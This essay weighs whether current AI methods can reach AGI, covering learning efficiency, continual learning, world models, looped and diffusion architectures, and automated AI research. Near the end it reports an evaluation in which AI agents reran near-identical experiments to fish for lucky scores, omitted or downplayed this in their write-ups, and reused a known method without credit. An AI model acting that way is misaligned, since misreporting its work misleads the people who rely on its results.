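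The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration in AI capabilities. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's might only mean that it adopted large-scale RL later. If so, existing methods gave each company a single acceleration, and there is no reason yet to expect another.

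But RL doesn't explain all of the speed-up. As Kaplan points out, Anthropic's pre-training loss has also been falling faster since early 2025, and that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. If automated research is the cause, Anthropic's progress should speed up again without a new kind of training.

According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, even for the latest mathematical results. Choosing good research questions may be harder to automate than answering them.

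### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion to try a different approach. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models need far more examples than people do, and what they learn carries over less reliably to new situations.

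Language models train on far more words than a child hears. A child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 160 million by age 15, and Olmo 3's pre-training text was roughly 25,000 times as long. Yet Sutskever observes that teenagers don't make some of the mistakes that models make. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

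Sutskever suspects that the choice of RL tasks explains part of this. If developers base these tasks on well-known tests, scores will rise faster than general ability. He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says another student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

One objection is that evolution has prepared people to learn. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped those skills. Because people still learn them well, he concludes that people have a better general method of learning than current models. This doesn't quite follow, since evolution could have shaped the memory and planning abilities that mathematics relies on. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think,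 which would make people harder to match.

Other researchers hope to get better generalisation from existing methods. After Google released Gemini 3, The Information reported that many of them saw better pre-training as the key. The results of 2026 partly support them. Models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, often from a single prompt, which they could not have done with memorised solutions alone. The comparison with an over-trained student now looks weak, at least in mathematics.

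But a model can perform very well after training on trillions of tokens and still learn slowly. Skills also transfer unevenly, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with mathematics training. A more direct test would be to teach people and models the same unfamiliar skill and count how many examples each needed.

Slow learning matters less where examples are easy to produce. Sutskever expects RL to benefit from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, but he says RL can achieve the same things without them, only more slowly. Similarly, a slow learner can still master programming if developers can generate millions of tasks. It will have much more trouble with one company's unwritten procedures or a rare disease.

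### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it loses whatever it learned during a task unless it keeps notes.

Patel considers this a huge bottleneck. He spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for jobs on his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, and unlike a human assistant, they didn't improve with practice. He thinks this kind of problem, not stodgy management, is why big companies haven't transformed their work with AI.

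AI companies pay a whole industry to build RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues that this would be a waste of money if AI that learns like a person were close, because the AI could learn Excel on the job.

The spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can teach a skill once and then copy it to every user. A $300,000 imitation of an office program costs 30 cents per user if a million people use it. Even if models could learn on the job, training them in advance on common skills might be cheaper. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that only one workplace needs, because the developer can't spread the cost across many users.

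Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, says that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. Others think that fine-tuning with a little RL would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, or that models can learn enough from a long context. An assistant who reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day gets through about 12.5 million in a year, and in 2024 Magic announced a model that could read 100 million at once. Fitting a year's record into the context is easier than getting a model to consistently avoid the mistakes recorded there.

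Sutskever agrees with Patel that continual learning is important. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Copies of such a system could pool what they learned in different jobs, which people can't do. Patel expects diminishing returns from this, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn much more than the next thousand.

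The main measurements of 2026 don't settle the dispute. The AI Security Institute, for example, bases its time horizons on tasks that it tests separately, so they don't measure whether a model learns on the job. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a model's hundredth task in the same workplace with its first.

### Learning from experience instead of imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, objects to starting from human text. Pre-training teaches a model what a person would probably write next. During this training the model doesn't act and learn from the results, so it never finds out whether a plan would have worked. In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, published an essay on what they called the era of experience. They argued that progress based on human data was slowing and that agents should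 learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable events in the world.

RL with verifiable rewards already partly achieves this. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, learned to reason without written chains of thought to imitate. But current RL consists mostly of separate tasks that each end with a grade, and models usually stop learning when developers release them. Silver and Sutton want learning to continue throughout an agent's life.

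Sutton also dislikes the compromise of adding RL to a language model. He told Patel in September 2025 that systems built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to systems that learn for themselves with more computation. The best example is Go, where AlphaGo began by imitating human games and a successor trained without them beat it easily within two years.

For language, the evidence so far favours training on text first. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, RL sometimes failed even after some pre-training. A system that learned only from experience would need much easier first tasks or a far better way to explore. Sutton may still be right in the long run, but his prediction has no date, so the success of text-based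 models can't refute it yet.

### Work that no program can check

When no program can check a model's work, a person or another model has to grade it during RL. Whether this is a fundamental obstacle or only an expense depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes.

If the model succeeds half the time and the grader randomly misgrades a fraction e of rollouts, the average difference in reward between successful and failed rollouts shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. The developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal.

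| Wrong verdicts | Average difference in reward | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Random grading mistakes therefore increase the compute needed for training without changing what the model learns. Systematic mistakes are worse because they do change what it learns. If the grader always scores a confident answer above a correct one, more rollouts will only make the model learn to sound confident sooner.

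Developers are now working on this. The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, an edited interview with OpenAI's Yann Dubois, describes a move in 2026 "from verifiable rewards to messy user utility". Such work can lag far behind. In the AI Security Institute's tests, extra tokens helped a great deal with research-level mathematics and hardly at all with medical advice. (That is a measure of test-time compute and not of RL, but in both cases the model needs to recognise a better answer.)

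Some researchers have put AI to work in messier settings. Robert Wiblin describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with complex tasks like these, and Wiblin calls the gap between their performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. These projects are closer to ordinary jobs than any benchmark, but they are few and varied, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the gap is closing.

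### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about objects, because nobody needs to write it down. He also argues that learning to predict words doesn't teach a model to predict the results of actions. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data how the world changes, then use that knowledge to plan.

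In 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because he thought no text explained this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he assumed. But describing what happens to the object is much easier than controlling a robot hand that has to pick it up.

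LeCun has also pointed out that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever replies that learner drivers already have excellent vision, and believes he himself could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. He thinks evolution may have produced this ability, so driving may be a poor example of fast learning in general.

A chapter on robots and other embodied AI in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues, as LeCun does, that text omits common sense. It adds that an agent can't learn how to act just by watching video. But it also concludes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that researchers have so far found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots.

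McGrew thinks existing models already help with robotics. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, whereas the start-up Physical Intelligence can spend only months on a wide range of tasks, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates, because it builds on frontier models. If he is right, pre-training is useful well beyond text, though robots still need a lot of training of their own.

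LeCun's objection applies mainly to the claim that AI will match people at everything. Neither Amodei's "country of geniuses" nor an automated AI researcher needs a body, so both could be built while robots are still clumsy.

### What researchers expect

The most quoted survey on this question comes from the same AAAI report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people took part in the survey. Among respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered every current approach, not just language models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that about 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so the result may not reflect opinion inside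 the leading laboratories.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI had introduced o1 only in September 2024 and most of the growth in RL came later. Among the shortcomings the report listed, agents have since improved a great deal at long-term planning, but the basic limitation in continual learning remains.

More recent surveys have covered other questions. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert's answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century. That is much later than Amodei's date, but an expert who gave a late date may have expected slow growth in compute rather than a need for new methods. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported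 in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This shows that they take the pace of progress seriously, but not whether they think existing methods are enough.

The same month, Stanford's AI100 study concluded that scaling was hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Whether that is right depends on what "scaling" means. The compute used in disclosed final training runs has stopped growing at its old rate, but pre-training loss has fallen faster than before.

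Several people and companies have made predictions specific enough to compare with events.

| Prediction | Made in | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The gains from scaling up pre-training have levelled off (Sutskever) | November 2024 | Wrong about pre-training as a whole, since loss has fallen sharply; more defensible for compute alone |
| AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | Far too cautious |
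| AI will "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks (OpenAI) | November 2025 | Correct for some software tasks |
| Scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing (Sutskever) | November 2025 | First half correct; second half too vague to test |
| A hundred times the scale would not transform everything (Sutskever) | November 2025 | Untested, as no company has disclosed such a run |
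| One or two more years of scaling will probably bring a "country of geniuses" (Amodei) | June 2026 | Due between mid-2027 and mid-2028 |
| "AGI 2027" (*State of AI Report*) | October 2026 | Hard to score, because it has no definition |

To clarify his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that scaling existing methods would leave "something important" missing (The Decoder, 2025). Because he didn't say what that was, the claim can't be proved wrong.

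In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected only very small discoveries in a year when its models went on to solve a Millennium Prize problem, even though it knew more than almost anyone about its own research. This mistake should make people less confident about predicting what existing methods can't do. But it doesn't show that the remaining gaps will close as quickly, because answers in mathematics are easy to check automatically and finding them doesn't require a model to learn a job over several months.

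Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the *State of AI Report* normally grades its own predictions. It rated two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition of AGI, the latest AGI prediction will be much harder to grade, and supporters and critics of scaling could both claim to have been right.

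## Candidate new methods and how to tell whether one changes the returns to compute

People who think existing methods won't be enough often call for a "new paradigm", a term as loosely defined as AGI. One way to make it testable is to ask how a method changes the curve relating compute to performance. A method may save a constant factor of compute, so the developer gets the same result with, say, a third of the compute at every scale. It may make the curve steeper, so the saving grows with compute. Or it may create a new use for compute, where adding more brings gains that existing uses can't. A constant saving is useful but doesn't change the returns to further compute, so "new paradigm" is best reserved for methods that make the curve steeper or create a new use for compute.

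### A constant saving and a steeper curve

Suppose an established method leaves a reducible loss of

R = (C/10²⁰)^(−0.15)

so that ten times the compute removes about 29% of it. Method A reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. Method B merely equals the established method at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its exponent is −0.18 instead of −0.15. Where the established method uses C, method B saves a factor of

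(C/10²⁰)^(1 − 0.15/0.18) = (C/10²⁰)^(1/6)

| Compute of the established method (FLOP) | Its reducible loss | Saving with method A | Saving with method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 3 times | 0.46 times (a loss) |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 3 times | none |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 3 times | 2.2 times |
| 10²⁴ | 0.25 | 3 times | 4.6 times |
| 10²⁶ | 0.13 | 3 times | 10 times |

A laboratory that tried both at 10¹⁸ FLOP would keep A and throw B away. B overtakes A only at about 7 × 10²² FLOP.

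A developer can test whether a method opens a new way to use compute by holding pre-training, RL and answer length fixed and adding compute only to the new method. The method passes if performance keeps rising over several tenfold increases and the best allocation of a large compute budget gives it a substantial share. If the gains stop after a doubling or two, the method is closer to a one-off improvement.

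### The transformer, better data and reinforcement learning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which every token can draw directly on all earlier ones. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text in order and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The transformer therefore made loss fall faster as compute grew. Four later refinements to it hardly changed that rate in these experiments, and mostly reduced the compute needed by a constant factor.

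The experiments were tiny, and their result conflicts with an earlier analysis. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to the record of published models and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. But newer models in that record also used more compute, so it is hard to tell a saving that grows with compute from one that grows over time. The controlled comparison therefore deserves more weight on this point.

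Better training data is harder to classify. The twelvefold gain that Patel and Han measured came from small models and may shrink in larger ones. In principle, data could change the slope. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted how fast loss falls with more text from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess as context grows. Their formula has no adjustable constants and matched measured curves on two collections of text. But a steeper curve on different text may only mean that the text is simpler. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), loss fell more slowly with additional data as the training material became more complex, from bare word-pair statistics to natural language. Until someone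 shows that the advantage of better data grows with compute on a fixed and demanding test, it counts as a constant saving.

RL with verifiable rewards created two new uses for compute, the RL training itself and the long chains of thought that it made worth generating. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss. Tillman thinks that test-time scaling, mostly through chains of thought trained this way, is probably what sped up general AI progress. Ord's objection is about how steep the new scaling curve is, not whether it exists. None of the ingredients was new. RL is decades old, and it became useful in language models once the base models succeeded often enough to earn rewards. The next paradigm could likewise be an old idea that models haven't yet been good enough to make work.

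### Whether an architecture can still change the slope

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the scaling exponents of today's language models. For example, they say a transformer's layers behave like an ensemble, averaging out one another's errors, so the error from limited depth shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If they are right, most design changes lower the loss curve without changing its slope, and near-term progress will come from constant factors. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture, but that theory only partly explains this and doesn't yet cover the transformer.

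There are exceptions. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites experiments in which convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did. The experiments used artificial languages with a built-in hierarchy that matches the structure of convolutional networks.

A more practical exception is model growth, which means starting with a shallow network and adding layers partway through training. The rationale is that networks learn simple patterns first, so they need less depth early on. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that growth reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and by more at larger scales. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute in their fit. Its loss matched their prediction, which corresponded to a 1.8-fold reduction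 in compute. The model also matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on a broad set of tests with about a twentieth of the compute, but most of that difference must come from other improvements made since 2020.

Growth therefore passes the test for a steeper curve, at least up to about 10²¹ FLOP, but the curve is only slightly steeper. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Magic's tens of ordinary changes together gave a saving of about fifty-fold. A large constant saving can be worth more than a small change in slope for any training run that anyone can afford.

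### Looped models

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped model sends it through some of the layers several times, feeding the result back in, before predicting the next token. It can therefore do more computation without writing anything. A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits from one step to the next, while a loop passes on an internal state of hundreds or thousands of numbers. But people can't read these intermediate steps as they can read a chain of thought.

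The largest tests of looped models mentioned in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) are Huginn and Ouro, which have up to about 3 billion parameters and were trained on the order of a trillion tokens. They often matched ordinary models with many more parameters. However, that comparison doesn't account for compute, and each extra loop takes as much compute as a fresh set of layers would.

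Schwethelm and colleagues compared the designs at equal compute, in 116 training runs. They replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with

N_once + r^φ × N_loop

where N_once counts the parameters that each token passes through once, N_loop counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0 it would do nothing. The measured value was 0.46. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops did about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. In a larger run, at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the four-loop model still trailed by 0.061 in loss, within the range from the smaller runs. So the handicap didn't disappear with scale, and it didn't grow.

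Loss doesn't capture all the effects of looping. In other equal-compute comparisons that Schwethelm and colleagues cite, looped models did worse on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning tests. The design of the loop also matters, since giving the model several parallel channels between loops raised φ to 0.65.

*Parcae* (2026) reports more favourable results for loops, because it holds the number of parameters fixed. With 140 or 370 million parameters, the best use of extra training compute was to increase loops and data together, in a predictable ratio. Adding loops is therefore a good way for a developer who is short of memory to use extra compute. But when the finished models ran extra loops at test time, the gains levelled off. Extending a chain of thought a thousandfold can improve results on some problems, but nobody has shown anything similar for loops.

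Looping may help more when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over, which makes large models memorise instead of learning general patterns. Adding loops increased depth without adding parameters, and the looped model matched the best ordinary model with 2.2 times less compute. They also grew models by adding loops during training, which reduced compute by a factor of 1.36 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Sharing weights between passes did not steepen the scaling curve on its own, so the benefit came from growing the models during training.

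### Learning during use

A model that learns on the job could in principle keep improving for as long as it works, so learning from experience would become another way to use compute. The direct approach is to keep training the model while people use it. As the model reads a document, it takes small training steps to predict the text better. This stores some of the content in its parameters, so it no longer has to look back at every earlier token.

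Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and elsewhere tested this in late 2025 with a method called TTT-E2E, on models of 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The models used longer contexts about as well as ordinary transformers did, up to 128,000 tokens, and processed text of that length 2.7 times as fast. They were much worse at retrieving an exact detail buried in the text, as one would expect from a compressed memory. The test only involved reading one long document, so it didn't show a model getting better at a job over months.

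Updating a model's parameters separately for each user after release raises practical problems. A training step on a piece of text takes about three times as much compute as only reading it. Chips also serve many users at once because those users share the same parameters. A separate copy of a 32-billion-parameter model would take 64 gigabytes per user at two bytes per parameter, so a developer has to restrict the updates to a small part of the model. New training can also overwrite old skills, and safety tests done before release may no longer apply once the model has changed.

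Notes and long contexts avoid all of this, and they have been improving. Epoch AI has models play the same board game ten times in a row to see whether they benefit from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially. Outside testers can't normally retrain these companies' models, so the improvement probably came from what the models could reread. Playing ten rounds of one game is very different from working in an office for a year, but the result weakens the claim that learning from practice requires changing a model's weights.

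### Predictive world models

LeCun's proposal for learning how the world behaves is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network predicts the description of the hidden or future part. Training measures the error between descriptions rather than pixels, so the model doesn't have to predict unpredictable detail such as the movement of every leaf. However, the encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every video the same description. A common remedy is to take the target description from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

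To plan, the system encodes the current scene and a picture of the goal. It then runs many action sequences through the predictor, picks the one that ends closest to the goal, carries out its first action and plans again. Trying more sequences takes more compute, so planning is a natural way to use extra compute at test time.

One of the largest published tests is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. It had about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is almost no evidence about how the returns to compute compare with those of language models, because the two kinds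 of model do different tasks and share no common measure of loss. A fair test would give a JEPA-style system and a robot controller built on a language model the same compute and the same robot data, at several scales.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models write several tokens at once. The model trains on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to fill them in. To write text, it starts with blanks and fills them in over a few rounds, usually beginning with the ones it is most confident about. Open diffusion models produce text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models of similar accuracy, and companies report speedups of up to ten times.

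The objection to diffusion language models has been the compute needed to train them. According to a widely cited result from 2025, they need 16 times as much as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check that figure.

| Method | Compute compared with an ordinary model, at 10²⁰ FLOP |
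|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old way of scoring | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they actually fill in tokens | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, improved architecture | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

Part of the gap was a measurement error, because the old score assumed that the model fills in tokens in random order, which it never does in use. Most of the remaining improvement comes from making diffusion models more like ordinary ones, which write one token at a time. A model that writes blocks of four tokens in sequence is already close to that, so it has less speed to gain from writing tokens in parallel.

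The fitted curves for diffusion are very slightly steeper, with exponents that differ by just 0.004. Because the difference is so small, Wang and colleagues warn against extrapolating the gap outside the measured range. Doing so would reduce the 12.8-fold handicap to about sixfold at 10²⁵ FLOP and eliminate it only beyond 10³⁶. The gap remained in a check at three times their largest fitted budget.

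Another version of diffusion replaces tokens with random ones, so the model also has to work out which are wrong. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted scaling curves to models of 25 to 570 million parameters and found that this did about as well as hiding tokens when compute was limited and better when training text was limited. Its largest run, at 10 billion parameters and about 10²² FLOP, matched the curves' predictions. Ant Group's LLaDA 2.0 is larger, at 100 billion parameters, but its developers converted it from an ordinary model, so it doesn't show how much compute it takes to train a diffusion model from scratch.

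On the evidence so far, diffusion needs more training by a constant factor and generates text faster by a constant factor. That could still be worthwhile, because diffusion uses arithmetic capacity that chips leave idle when they generate one token at a time, and faster generation would also reduce the time RL rollouts take.

### Why gains at small scale disappear

Many promising ideas do well in a small experiment but add nothing to a large model. Sometimes the large model learns what the idea supplies anyway. A rule that makes grammar easier, for example, helps a network that hasn't yet learned grammar well. An idea can also overlap with others. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from separate changes and expected a combined factor of 21.7, but measured 7.9.

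Poor tuning can produce the same pattern. If researchers carefully adjust the learning rate for their new method but use old settings for the baseline, their comparison measures the effect of the tuning as well as the method. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* adds that tuning may help some model sizes more than others, which changes the slope of the fitted curve as well as its height. A baseline that is scaled up badly can also make a saving appear to grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters brought larger savings at larger scales only because the older rule was further from the best ratio there.

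A change can also look better by luck. If a team tries 20 useless changes and keeps the best, that change will typically look almost two standard deviations better than the baseline.

To rule these out, researchers need to tune every method separately at each size, train at four or more budgets spanning at least a hundredfold range, repeat some runs with different random seeds, and publish a forecast for a much larger run before doing it. They should also count all the compute and report both running time and FLOP. The studies of growth, loops and diffusion meet much of this standard. In each, researchers checked the curve beyond the range of the fit, by factors of 8, 20 and 3. But the largest of those checks used about a thousandth of the compute of Olmo 3 Think 32B, so any of the curves could still bend before the scale at which leading companies train.

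### Who will find the next method

A learning rule discovered by machine has already outperformed those designed by people. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL in *Nature*. In ordinary RL, people write the rule that turns an agent's experience into updates, such as GRPO's formula for advantages. In DiscoRL, a second neural network takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The system trains many agents with this rule, estimates how a small change in the rule would have affected their later rewards, and adjusts the rule to increase them. After training on 57 Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed all the human-designed ones on those games, and it outperformed several leading methods on games that weren't used to train it.

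People still chose what kind of network would produce the rule, and the search needed thousands of episodes, each using little compute, to test whether a change helped. For a large language model, one such trial can cost millions of dollars. There would be the same doubts about a rule discovered on small models as about any other small-scale gain.

Language-model agents can search more freely, since they can rewrite any part of the program. The AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models try, on their own and without internet access, to design a better optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. In 153 runs, the stronger models chose and interpreted their experiments much better than the weaker ones. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

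In October 2026, Epoch AI set agents a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked them to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which came from a recent paper they hadn't seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on.

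GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, in Fable 5's words "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. Reporting noise as progress is a particular problem in this field, where noise is already one of the main reasons that gains disappear.

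Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's results, so they also had difficulty implementing a known idea.

The test could make agents look worse or better than they are. It covers one paper, and Epoch AI calls the results early. It also compares each agent with a success chosen afterwards. Most human researchers, given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet, wouldn't have come up with SDPO either, and the paper's authors could draw on colleagues and unpublished failures. But SDPO is an improvement within RL, so an agent that matched it would still not have found a new paradigm. The test also becomes outdated quickly, because each new generation of models is trained on the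 previous year's papers.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in June, when, according to The Decoder, it said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those decisions may include the ones that matter most for finding new methods. Better ideas also won't remove the need for large experiments. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of RL recipes used over a hundred times as many GPU-hours as Epoch AI gave each agent.
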